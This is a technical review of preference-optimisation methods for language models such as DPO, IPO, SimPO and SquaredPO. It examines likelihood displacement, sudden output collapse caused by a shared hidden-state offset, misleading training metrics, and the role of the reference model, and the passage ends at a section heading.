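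N-DPO did better than DPO on all three models. The relative gain on Llama was 15%, although the paper's text gives it as more than 20%. DPO lowered Llama's average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks by 3.3 points, while N-DPO raised it by 3.0. With N-DPO, the chosen answers kept roughly their original likelihood, and the extreme drops in the probability of single tokens became smaller. This supports the idea that uncontrolled drift does harm. However, N-DPO uses average probabilities per token, so it does not hold the pair's true total constant. Im and colleagues did not test IPO.

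Asadi and colleagues tried two constraints on the pair in C-3DPO, a method later renamed C2-DPO. One keeps the sum of the two probabilities constant. The other keeps the sum of the two log-probabilities constant, so that a margin of 10 nats consists of a 5-nat rise and a 5-nat fall. They add the constraint to the DPO loss as a penalty. For the logarithmic version with a squared penalty, the term is

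0.0002 × (log-ratio of chosen + log-ratio of rejected)²

where each log-ratio compares the policy with the reference model. If both answers fall by 50 nats, this adds 2 to the loss, but if they fall by 5 and 15 nats it adds only 0.08. The penalty thus acts mainly against severe displacement.

Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the models' answers to 200 held-out prompts, over ten random seeds. The logarithmic versions of the constraint beat both DPO and the versions that conserve the sum of probabilities. Conserving that sum should have worked best if leakage out of the pair were the whole problem. The logarithmic constraint also beat DPO on a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model. Asadi and colleagues say the penalty could be added to other losses, but they did not try it with IPO. They also found that the best models usually raised the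 probability of some unseen answers.

Two other remedies rebalance the gradients. Chen and colleagues rescale the updates for the chosen and rejected answers according to the lengths of their gradients, so that, to first order, the chosen answer's probability never falls. On Mistral-7B this raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4, but the uncorrected model may have been broken, since its scores on three benchmarks match, to two decimals, those of a run with another loss that scored 0% on arithmetic. On Qwen2.5-7B the gain was only 0.5 points. Yan and colleagues' simpler version, Flex-DPO, uses a slightly smaller beta for the rejected answer. It beat DPO by 0.2 points on MATH and 1.0 on SuperCLUE-Math, and beat IPO by about as much. These gains are too small to confirm the mechanism.

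### Changing the divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, start from the penalty in the original objective. They prove that DPO's derivation gives exactly the same loss if the KL penalty covers only the two answers in the pair and ignores all others. Under that weaker penalty, the best policy gives each answer in the pair a log-ratio of

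(reward − highest reward of any unseen answer) / beta − 1

If some unseen answer is at least as good, both answers in the pair lose at least one nat of log probability, which leaves them with at most 37% of their original probability. The −1 in the formula comes from the KL penalty on a single answer, t log t, where t is the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. This function is smallest at t = 0.37, not at t = 1. The formula also applies to IPO, with the average win rate as the reward, because IPO starts from the same KL penalty.

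One remedy is to choose a penalty function of the probability ratio t whose minimum is at t = 1 or above. The function (log t)²/2 gives a method called SquaredPO. Despite its name, SquaredPO keeps DPO's logistic loss and only divides each log-ratio inside it by t. When a chosen answer has fallen by 5 nats, its log-ratio counts about 150 times as much as in DPO, so further falls increase the loss sharply.

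They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs with beta at 0.01, updating only small added matrices. GPT-4 compared summaries of 512 validation posts with the starting model's. The comparison included χPO, an earlier method whose penalty function has its minimum at t = 0.57:

| Method | Minimum of penalty (t) | Win rate, epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.37 | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
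| χPO | 0.57 | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| SquaredPO | 1 | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

Of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The theory predicts a higher rate under DPO. In a second test, with Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback, the rates were 36% and 1.6%, so an unbroken fall is not inevitable under DPO.

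SquaredPO's stability is evidence that a model can train for several epochs on a logistic outer loss without being ruined, even though that loss has no finite target and a flat tail. But the comparison with DPO is heavily confounded by how far each method has to move the model. In the final T5 batch, beta times the average margin was 7.3. To reach that value at beta = 0.01, DPO needs a margin of more than 700 nats, while SquaredPO reaches it when the rejected answer has fallen by 5 nats and the chosen one has not moved. SquaredPO may be stable largely because it barely has to change the model, and its win rate never rose more than about a point above 50%. Pipano and colleagues did not tune beta for either method or include IPO. A DPO run with a much larger beta, matched to SquaredPO in how far it moves from the reference model, would show whether the new penalty has any benefit beyond keeping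 the model close to the reference.

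## Why can the text break down suddenly while the loss keeps improving?

Likelihood displacement is gradual, but the T5 summaries deteriorated within a few thousand steps while the training loss kept falling. Li and colleagues describe a mechanism that can turn gradual drift into sudden breakdown. In their runs, preference training shifted the model's hidden states in nearly the same way for chosen and rejected answers, so the loss barely changed as the shift grew. Once the shift was large enough, a single token became the most likely next token almost everywhere. They show this for a loss that pushes answers much further apart than standard DPO does, and did not train any model with IPO.

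### Good rankings, broken text

The main loss is a logistic ranking loss that scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model. The main dataset has 5,383 prompts for a driving agent, each with four answers ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. Other runs used pairs from UltraFeedback. Most runs trained only an adapter (small added matrices). The usual training length was three epochs.

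Over 504 training steps with this loss, Llama-2-7B learned to put the best answer first on 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, but by the end 96% of its samples were degenerate. Most of them repeated "textt", a fragment the original model almost never produced.

Fourteen of 17 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, collapsed within six times the usual training budget, including six that collapsed within the usual budget. In twelve of the fourteen, a single token dominated the output. In the other two, most samples cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Llama-3.2-3B did not collapse. Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B did not either, but they trained for at most three times the usual budget, so they might have collapsed later.

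The collapse also occurs without adapters. When Li and colleagues trained all of Llama-2-7B's parameters, the onset of collapse tracked the sum of the learning rates over the steps so far. They used two earlier runs to predict that a third would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250.

### A shift that the loss barely registers

A token's score is the dot product of the final hidden state and a vector specific to that token. If training adds the same vector to the hidden state at every position, each token's score changes by its own fixed amount throughout the text, and some tokens gain far more than others.

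Li and colleagues estimate b, which they call the common-mode offset, by averaging the difference between the trained and original hidden states over many rejected answers. The offset was nearly the same for different prompts, and the offsets for chosen and rejected answers had cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.996.

They then added b alone to the original model's hidden states. In four runs that had collapsed, it lowered the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the per-token margin between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats on average. To first order, the change in the margin is

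(g_chosen − g_rejected) · b

where each g is the average gradient of an answer's per-token log-probability with respect to the hidden states. The loss therefore constrains b along only one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The measured cosine between b and that direction was at most 0.16.

The offset can grow without lowering the loss because the answers share the network's parameters. An update that makes a rejected answer less likely also moves the hidden states of the chosen one, and a ranking loss has little gradient to reverse the shift they share. The same argument applies to the squared loss. Even plain supervised fine-tuning produced a shared offset, although it raised no token's score by more than 3.4 nats. *MetaSteer* (2026) similarly describes DPO as adding a roughly fixed direction to the hidden states across examples.

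### Why a steady drift looks abrupt

Li and colleagues compare two quantities at each position. The base gap is how far the original model's favourite token scores above the token that may take over. The gain is how much the offset raises the second token relative to the first. The offset alone puts the new token on top once

dose = gain / base gap

exceeds 1.

In their UltraFeedback experiments, the median base gap was 17.5 nats. Suppose that only these two tokens compete, that the gap is the same at every position, and that an answer has 31 tokens:

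| Dose | Gain (nats) | Chance of the new token at one position | Answers containing it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| 0.75 | 13.1 | 1.2% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 15.8 | 15% | 99% |
| 1 | 17.5 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 1.25 | 21.9 | 99% | nearly 100% |

If the gain grows at a constant rate, the first half of the drift barely changes the text, and then nearly every answer goes wrong within a much shorter period. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the text doesn't change until the dose reaches 1.

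The measured runs behaved similarly. In nine collapsing models, the new token went from ranking first at under 10% of positions to ranking first at more than half within 100 to 300 steps. Across 510 snapshots, it never ranked first at more than half of positions while the median dose was below 1. But a dose above 1 was not always enough to make a token this dominant. In Llama-3.2-3B, the dose reached 2.75 for the ordinary fragment "e", but that token ranked first at only 29% of positions and the text stayed nearly as fluent as before.

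Squeezing would favour tokens that were already likely, but these tokens typically started 17 to 39 nats below the most likely token. Many are rare tokens with unusually large output vectors, so the same offset gives them a larger gain. But on UltraFeedback, Llama-2 collapsed onto the ordinary token "Conf".

### Evidence that the offset causes the collapse

Li and colleagues intervened on the offset in four ways:

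- **Keeping it.** Adding only the offset to the original hidden states put the new token on top at nearly every position. Adding only the rest of the change rarely did.
- **Hiding it.** They subtracted the offset from the rejected answers' hidden states before computing the loss. On Llama-2 with the driving data, no token took over.
- **Injecting it.** Adding the offset to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse on every held-out prompt. Random vectors of the same length did not. A quarter of the offset was too weak, but half was enough.
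- **Removing it.** Subtracting half of the offset's effect on the token scores of a collapsed model cut the share of degenerate answers on 60 prompts from 100% to 0%.

Together, these results are strong evidence that the offset causes this form of collapse, but they do not show that preventing the collapse preserves quality. The repaired model wrote normal text but still did not use the answer format in the training data. On UltraFeedback, a reward model scored the untreated run's answers higher than the original model's on 25% of prompts, and with the offset hidden, that figure was 20%.

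Some remedies for likelihood displacement also fell short. With the per-token loss on Llama-2 at three times the usual budget, adding N-DPO, DPOP or a fine-tuning loss still left 71% to 81% of the displaced probability on one token. Hiding the offset and penalising it directly brought that share below 20% and reduced ranking accuracy only slightly.

### How far each loss keeps pushing

Li and colleagues treat a logistic loss as having stopped pushing when beta times the margin reaches 5, where its slope is about 1% of the initial value. The corresponding margin per token is the loss's demand:

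per-token average: demand = 5 / beta

sum over the answer: demand = 5 / (beta × answer length)

The per-token loss uses beta = 0.12, which requires 42 nats per token. SimPO also has no reference model and averages over tokens, but it uses beta = 2.5 and adds a small target margin, so it requires 2.4 nats per token. Standard DPO sums over the whole answer. With beta = 0.1 and an average of 182 tokens per answer, it requires only 0.3 nats per token.

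The table shows Llama-2-7B runs, all trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The win rate is the share of 300 prompts on which a reward model rated the trained model's answer higher than the original model's.

| Loss | Demand (nats per token) | Budget | Dose | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | usual | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO, all parameters | 2.4 | usual | 0.33 | 0.7% | 10% |
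| SimPO, all parameters | 2.4 | three times | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 0.3 | usual | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 0.3 | three times | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Standard DPO stayed far below the threshold even after nine epochs. SimPO crossed it with longer training, but its answers had already turned into strings of unrelated words, which standard repetition counts do not detect. Adding SimPO's offset alone to the original model did not reproduce this damage, so text can also break down without one token taking over.

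High demand alone does not push the dose past 1, at least within the usual budget. When Li and colleagues lowered DPO's beta as far as 0.0003, its demand rose to about 92 nats per token, more than twice that of the loss that collapsed, but the dose passed 1 only in runs with per-token averaging. This complicates their view that DPO is stable because its demand is low. SimPO's later collapse also shows that a loss can collapse without its demand exceeding the 17.5-nat base gap.

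The demand of IPO follows from its target margin of 1/beta nats per answer. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues did not train it:

IPO demand = 1 / (beta × answer length)

At beta = 0.1 and 182 tokens, IPO's target is 0.05 nats per token, about a fifth of what DPO requires. If a low requirement protects DPO, IPO should be safer still. The protection would come from ending the push early rather than from the pull back toward the target, which reduces the margin but has almost no effect on a shift that both answers share. It would also depend on summing over the answer's tokens. If a developer averaged over them instead and kept beta at 0.1, the target would be 10 nats per token.

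The same change affects the logistic loss. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, documentation for a widely used training program, lists a length-normalised version as an option. By Li and colleagues' formula, switching to it while keeping beta at 0.1 would raise the requirement to 50 nats per token.

### Training metrics that miss the failure

Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked held-out answer pairs more accurately tended to write worse text. The rank correlation between held-out accuracy and win rate was −0.78 with one reward model as judge and −0.79 with another (−1 would be a perfect reversal). DPO ranked 63% to 64% of held-out pairs correctly and won on about two thirds of prompts, while the long SimPO run that trained all parameters ranked 76% correctly and won on 7%.

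Much of this correlation reflects differences between losses, so it does not by itself show what happens as one model trains. In a SimPO run that started from a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, the model's accuracy rose from 67% to 75% between the usual and the tripled budget, while its win rate against the starting model fell from 63% to 34%.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found a similar reversal with standard DPO. They trained Pythia-2.8B on a dialogue dataset and measured how often the model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Early in the epoch, this accuracy rose along with the win rate. As the weights moved further from their starting values, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test pairs was still improving.

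The loss can also fall without changing which answer the model prefers. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by c nats, the trained model favours the chosen one only when the pair's logistic loss is below log(1 + exp(−beta × c)). With beta = 0.1 and c = 20, the loss must fall from 0.69 to below 0.13 before the preference changes. In the Pythia run, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misordered pairs by the time validation loss was lowest.

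*Preference learning made easy* (2025) likewise reports that, in a simulation with only three possible answers, some policies have a lower DPO loss than others but also a lower win rate. The problem also occurs in video generation. When Du, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained video generators with DPO in *Reg-DPO*, the loss dropped quickly while prediction errors grew on both preferred and rejected videos, and the output often degenerated into grid-like blurs.

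Hugging Face's trainer logs the loss, reward margins, ranking accuracy and the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. These are all computed on answers in the dataset, so a developer also needs to sample text from the model and judge it. A fall in the chosen answer's log-probability is an ambiguous warning because it often accompanies improvement. The offset may give an earlier signal. In seven of nine collapsing models, the token that eventually took over was among the eight tokens that the offset raised most, up to 1,200 steps beforehand. Li and colleagues found this only by looking back at completed runs, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

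### Why did DPO collapse in one study and not in the other?

The stable Llama-2 run conflicts with the T5 experiment, in which standard DPO at the same beta did collapse. The two runs differ in several ways:

| | T5 (collapsed) | Llama-2 (stable) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 770 million | 7 billion, adapter only |
| Starting model | Fine-tuned | Base |
| Typical answer length | About 31 tokens | About 182 tokens |
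| Demand at beta = 0.1 | 1.6 nats per token | 0.3 nats per token |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁴, Adafactor | 10⁻⁵ |
| Steps of 32 pairs | 20,000 | About 4,400 |
| Epochs | 7 to 10 | 9 |

Answer length is the most promising explanation. The summaries are short by design, since *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) kept only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reports median lengths of 32 tokens for chosen summaries in the preference data and 30 for rejected ones. At beta = 0.1, standard DPO therefore requires about six times as much margin per token on these summaries as on UltraFeedback. The final T5 margin of 73.2 nats is about 2.4 nats per token, which happens to equal the per-token margin SimPO requires.

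The same calculation is also consistent with the stability of the squared-loss runs. On the summaries, IPO requires 0.3 nats per token at beta = 0.1, the same as DPO in the stable Llama-2 run, and 0.06 at beta = 0.5. But the low-beta DPO runs on UltraFeedback required far more nats per token without crossing the threshold, which suggests that something else in the T5 setup also mattered.

A high learning rate is a strong candidate for the cause. *From r to Q* (2024) reports a standard DPO run on the same summaries with Pythia-2.8B, at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for one epoch. Agarwal and colleagues used a rate 200 times as high for about ten times as many steps. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Adafactor in its original form multiplies the rate by the typical size of the weights. If that size is around 0.03, the T5 rate was effectively about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is still six times the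 Pythia rate.

This matters because the point at which collapse began in Li and colleagues' full-parameter runs tracked the summed learning rate. They ran full-parameter training with standard DPO only for the usual budget, about 1,500 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and the model did not collapse. On the same assumption about weight size, the T5 run's summed learning rate was about twice that run's total when its summaries peaked in quality, and about eight times that total when they were collapsing at step 5,000. The full-parameter Llama-2 run may have stopped too early to show a decline.

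The number of epochs cannot explain the difference, since it was about the same in both studies. Model size probably doesn't explain it either. In the one-epoch experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the smallest Pythia model declined first. Under Li and colleagues' per-token loss, however, several 7- and 8-billion-parameter models collapsed within the usual training budget, while Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters did not. The extra KL penalty in the T5 run should have made that run more stable. Li and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning increased the base gap by at most 22%.

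The T5 summaries may have failed in a different way. The long SimPO run started from a fine-tuned model, as the T5 runs did, and had a demand of 3 nats per token. Its quality fell sharply, but no token took over, and the dose for every token stayed below 0.4. Without sample summaries from the T5 runs, it is unclear whether they crossed the threshold or degraded in this more diffuse way.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying demand and learning rate independently while training all parameters. On the summaries, raising DPO's beta from 0.1 to about 0.6 would match the demand of the stable Llama-2 run. On UltraFeedback, lowering it to about 0.017 would match that of the T5 run. Each setting should run at a low and a high learning rate for the same number of steps, with sampled text judged and the dose measured regularly. If demand determines whether training collapses,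 changing beta should move the collapse from one dataset to the other. If the learning rate does, training on both datasets should break down at the high rate and remain stable at the low one. Running IPO on the summaries at beta = 0.02 would give it the same demand as the logistic T5 run and test whether IPO's stability comes only from a smaller target.

Two easier checks could use existing runs. At beta = 0.5, the logistic loss again requires 0.3 nats per token on the summaries, so Agarwal and colleagues' unpublished curves for that setting would be informative. If they saved the models, they could also measure the offset directly, which requires only the starting model and a later checkpoint.

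## What difference does the reference distribution make?

On the Reddit summaries, replacing the reference model in the loss with a uniform distribution made little difference, and the logistic runs collapsed either way. But that experiment varied only one of four roles that a reference model can play:

- the divisor inside the loss, which determines where the margin is zero
- the starting point of training
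- the anchor of a KL penalty, computed on answers that the policy samples
- the source of the answers that raters compare

In the simplest recipe, one supervised fine-tuned model fills all four roles, so a finding about "the reference model" could concern any of them. Three papers vary different combinations of these roles. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a deliberately degraded model as both divisor and starting point. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He et al., 2026) analyses repeated rounds in which both the divisor and the data change. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim et al., 2026) compares losses with and without a reference model. In an earlier experiment, Chen, Malladi and colleagues, whose work on ranking accuracy came up in the previous section, changed only the weight of the divisor.

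| Experiment | Role varied |
|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, uniform base policy | Divisor |
| Chen, Malladi and colleagues, scaled reference term | Divisor |
| Yang and colleagues, spoiled model | Divisor and starting point together |
| Jang and colleagues, reference-free losses | Divisor, along with other changes to the loss |
| Yan and colleagues, on-policy and off-policy pairs | Source of the answers |
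| Chen, He and colleagues, repeated rounds | Divisor and source of the answers |

### When the reference model favours the rejected answer

Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 30 nats higher than the chosen one. At beta = 0.1, the squared loss reaches zero at a margin of 10 nats. The policy then still favours the rejected answer by 20 nats, making it about 500 million times as likely as the chosen one. Reversing the ranking would require a margin above 30 nats. At 30 nats, the squared loss is (3 − 1)² = 4, four times its value before training.

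The logistic loss can reverse the reference model's ranking, but only if raters agree strongly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues show that perfect optimisation of either DPO or the older KL-penalised objective adds the best logistic margin to the reference model's preference. The table adds the best margin worked out earlier for each loss to a reference preference of −30 nats. If the sum is negative, the best policy still favours the rejected answer.

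| Share of labels for the chosen answer | Logistic optimum (nats) | Squared optimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | −19 | −25 |
| 90% | −8 | −22 |
| 99% | +16 | −20.2 |
| 100% | infinite | −20 |

The logistic optimum changes sign at about 95% agreement, but the squared optimum never does because its finite target also limits how large an error in the reference model it can correct.

Logistic training usually stops far from its optimum. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested four openly available preference-tuned models on data with several raters per pair. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 40% to 42% of pairs. With perfect optimisation, they would have done so in 93% to 99% of pairs at the median of the beta values considered.

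A wrong ranking is not always a fault. Every extra token lowers the log-probability of a whole answer, so the reference model may give a higher probability to the rejected answer merely because it is shorter. At one nat per token, a difference of thirty tokens would account for the whole gap in the example. Averaging the log-probability over tokens raised the four models' accuracy to 53% or 54%, so length explains only part of the problem. A policy can also write a third answer, so it never has to choose between these two. Chen, Malladi and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

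### How much weight should the divisor have?

The size of the reference model's preferences is partly arbitrary. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, points out that raising all its probabilities to some power and renormalising them leaves every ranking unchanged but alters every log-ratio. Cho therefore gives the reference term its own scale. With s for this scale relative to beta, the logistic loss becomes

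log(1 + exp(−beta × (policy log-ratio − s × reference log-ratio)))

where each log-ratio is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. DPO has s = 1, and s = 0 removes the reference model from the loss. The table shows how strongly this loss pushes on two pairs at the start of training, when the policy is a copy of the reference model and beta is 0.1. The maximum push is 1.

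| s | Reference favours the rejected answer by 30 nats | Reference favours the chosen answer by 30 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Cho argues that a heavily weighted reference model limits learning mostly to pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly, and the bottom row is consistent with this. Cho also expects almost no learning at s = 1 if training starts from the reference model. That holds for the hinge loss in the post, which is zero at the start, but the logistic loss initially gives every pair's gradient half its maximum weight.

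Under the squared loss, removing the divisor can greatly increase how far the policy has to move. With a 10-nat target and s = 0, the policy in the example must shift the log-ratio by 40 nats instead of 10. If the reference model favours the chosen answer by 30 nats, the loss reduces that preference by 20 nats. The uniform base policy may have made so little difference on the Reddit summaries because such short texts start with smaller gaps.

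Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on dialogue data for five epochs at each of nine values of s from 0 to 2. They picked the best model at each value and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its answers. When s was large, ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together. The two diverged in models whose weights had moved far from their starting point, as in the Pythia run described earlier. The divisor can therefore help keep a policy near its starting point, even though the data and the starting point stay the same.

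### Does a negative target trap DPO?

Yang and colleagues object that DPO only requires the policy to improve on the reference model, not to favour the chosen answer outright. As beta grows without limit, the DPO loss divided by beta approaches a hinge loss:

max(0, reference log-ratio − policy log-ratio)

The target of this hinge loss is the reference log-ratio, which is −30 in the example. A policy at −29 has zero loss even though it still strongly favours the rejected answer. With the logistic loss at beta = 0.1, training starts at −30 and continues to raise the log-ratio well above it.

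One condition for DPO to be sound is that the best KL-penalised policy favours the chosen answer. By one estimate, this condition fails for 45.5% of the pairs in a dataset based on UltraFeedback. The reference model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its log-ratios between chosen and rejected answers have a standard deviation of 46.7 nats. In this estimate, the reward shifts the log-ratios by an average of only 0.2 nats at beta = 0.1. That implies a reward gap of 0.02, or a Bradley-Terry win probability of 50.5%. Preferences so close to a coin toss are implausible, so the reward scores are probably on too small a scale. If the log-ratios are roughly normally distributed, a shift of 22 nats, which corresponds to 90% agreement, would still leave the condition failing for about 28% of pairs.

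They also claim that DPO has weak gradients on these pairs, which would trap the policy between the reference model's ranking and the correct one. This cannot be true at the start of training, because the policy then equals the reference model, as their appendix notes. The margin is therefore zero, and the push is one half whichever response the reference model favours. The push falls to 0.047 by the time a 30-nat error is corrected, and to 0.00005 for a 100-nat error. But it fades just as fast on pairs that the reference model ranked correctly, and Adam can offset much of the fading. Large errors are slow to correct because the policy has further to move. The squared loss can trap the policy, because its minimum can lie between the reference model's ranking and the correct one.

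### Do DPO and RLHF have different optima?

According to the main theorem of Yang and colleagues, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) optimise the same objective only if the best penalised policy favours the chosen answer in every pair. Their own formulas point the other way. For both methods they derive

best log-ratio = reference log-ratio + reward gap / beta

This equation holds whether the result is positive or negative, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues likewise derive the shared optimum without placing any condition on the reference model.

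The proof that the methods differ starts from the RLHF optimum and shows that slightly raising the probability of the chosen answer lowers the DPO loss. This step doesn't use the assumption that the reference model is badly wrong, so it would work equally well on a pair that the reference model ranks correctly. It works because it counts only comparisons that the chosen answer won. If the data also included comparisons that the chosen answer lost, as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the same change would raise the total loss.

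The two optima therefore differ because of unanimous labels, not because of a poor reference model. With labels in the right proportions, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, which may favour the rejected answer. Yang and colleagues accept this outcome for RLHF as the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, and the same defence applies to DPO. Anyone who finds it unacceptable can object to the penalised objective itself, or use a smaller beta or a better reference model.

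### Testing the constrained alternative

Their remedy, constrained preference optimization, adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards a higher log-ratio for chosen answers. In the resulting loss, the policy must exceed an extra margin m:

loss = log(1 + exp(−(beta z − m)))

m = g × (1/reference(chosen) + 1/reference(rejected))

The constant g sets the strength, and Yang and colleagues use 0.25. The formula as written is unusable for text, because an answer with a log-probability of −120 contributes a factor of about 10⁵² to m, and the loss would push every pair at full strength indefinitely. A workable version needs larger numbers in the denominators, such as average probabilities per token. In Yang and colleagues' analysis of the hinge limit, m is 2g, which moves the target by 5 nats at beta = 0.1 and would not be enough to correct the 30-nat error.

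They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with this loss and several others. The table gives win rates on two sets of general instructions, with the AlpacaEval 2 figures corrected for length:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| IPO | 20.4% | 26.9% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| Constrained | 26.6% | 32.6% |

The constrained loss comes first on both, but the other methods look poorly tuned. On the same model and dataset, Jang and colleagues obtained 46.6% for DPO and 48.0% for IPO on AlpacaEval 2. The starting model also scored higher in their evaluation, at 22.9%, but the gain from DPO was still about twice as large.

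The experiment with a spoiled reference model tests the theory more directly. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then trained it on the remaining pairs, using the spoiled model as divisor and starting point. A newer judge, GPT-4.1, scored the results on AlpacaEval 2:

| Data used for spoiling | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | Constrained |
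|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

The constrained loss did much better each time, although the spoiling hurt it too, since the same judge gave it 34.0% with the original model. The experiment cannot show whether DPO did badly because it divided by a poor model or because it started from one. Training from the spoiled model while dividing by the original, and the reverse, would separate these two possible causes.

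Another comparison suggests that negative targets are not the main problem. Yang and colleagues trained a version of DPO that replaces every negative reference log-ratio with zero. It scored 23.9%, ten points below the constrained loss. They also propose, but did not test, a second method with stronger guarantees. When its smoothing is sharp, this method raises every reference log-ratio below a chosen positive threshold to that threshold, which is nearly the same operation as in the version that did poorly.

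### What the data contribute

For the squared loss, the separate effects of the divisor and the data are visible in an exact formula. Take a prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. Let P be the table of win probabilities between them, and μ the distribution from which both answers in each comparison are drawn. The best policy is

best policy ∝ reference × softmax(B P μ)

Pμ lists each answer's average win rate against answers from μ, and the softmax exponentiates the entries and rescales them to sum to one. B is 2/beta in this report's notation. Chen, He and colleagues write B as beta, so a larger beta in their paper means a weaker KL penalty.

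At beta = 0.1, B is 20. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the data can change the log-odds between two answers by at most 20 nats. The data therefore cannot reverse a 30-nat preference in the reference model, even if every rater prefers the other answer.

The distribution the answers are sampled from also affects which one ranks first. Suppose a beats both b and c 51% of the time, and b always beats c. If all three are equally common in the data, b has an average win rate of 66% and a only 51%, so b ranks first under the squared loss even though a beats every rival more often than not. If c makes up just 1% of the data and a and b are about equally common, a ranks first. Chen, He and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution always ranks an answer that beats every rival first. DPO's optimum also depends on the sampling distribution, except when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry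 model exactly.

### Refreshing the reference model and the data

Developers often train in rounds, collecting comparisons of the latest model's answers and sometimes making that model the new reference. Trust-Region DPO, which Chen, He and colleagues cite as an example, refreshes the reference to stabilise training. They model such rounds with two settings:

- α says how closely the new divisor follows the latest policy. At 0 the original reference model stays in place, and at 1 the latest policy replaces it.
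- λ is the share of sampled answers that come from the latest policy.

If the difference between two answers' win rates settles down, the update rule implies that the log-odds between them settle at

reference log-odds + B × (difference in win rates) / (1 − α)

At α = 0.9, the total shift is ten times what the same win rates would give in one round, so a 10-nat target can become 100 nats. At α = 1, the shifts keep adding up, and the squared loss has no finite target over the whole process. A refresh also resets the margin to zero, which restores the logistic push on a well-fitted pair to one half.

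Chen, He and colleagues prove that this leads to concentration when the answers have a consistent order and preferences are stronger between answers further apart in that order. With α = 1, all probability ends up on the best answer. With α below 1, the other answers keep some probability, but their share can become tiny as B/(1 − α) grows. They prove similar results for DPO.

Preferences can also form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose each of three answers beats the next with probability q, and both the original reference model and the fixed data source are uniform. Equal probabilities are then a fixed point of the IPO rounds, but the policy moves away from it and oscillates if

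α² + (B λ (q − 1/2))² / 3 > 1

At α = 1 this happens with any cycle, as long as some of the data are fresh. With a fixed reference model, entirely fresh data and beta = 0.1, it happens once q exceeds 58.7%. For DPO at the same beta, the threshold is 54.3%, half as far from 50%. This matches the earlier finding that a logistic loss initially behaves like a squared loss with half the beta.

For IPO they also prove convergence from any starting policy if

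α + (B λ / 2) × ‖P − 1/2‖ < 1

The norm is the largest factor by which the table of win probabilities, with 1/2 subtracted from every entry, can stretch a vector. In the three-answer cycle with the same settings, the condition based on this norm guarantees convergence up to q = 55.8%, not far below the point where oscillation starts. The corresponding condition for DPO is too strict to be useful. It depends on the square of the smallest sampling probability, so with four answers and half the data from a fixed uniform source, it requires a beta above 128.

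To test the IPO results, Chen, He and colleagues built tables of win probabilities, each covering four answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. For each pair of answers, they picked one rated quality at random, such as correctness or verbosity, and converted the difference in scores into a win probability. Of the 7,497 tables, 118 contained cycles and 4,924 were strongly ordered. Over 3,000 rounds, raising α or B increased the average size of the oscillations for the tables with cycles and drove policies towards a single answer for the strongly ordered ones. An ordinary beta of 0.1 would correspond to a B larger than any in their illustrated examples.

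These experiments apply the exact formula without training a language model, so they leave out the shared parameters and partial optimisation of real training. The cycles are also partly artificial, because they come from judging different pairs by different qualities. The plots are labelled with the product of B and λ, but λ stayed at one half throughout, so they show the effect of a weaker penalty, not of fresher data.

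### Removing the reference model from the loss

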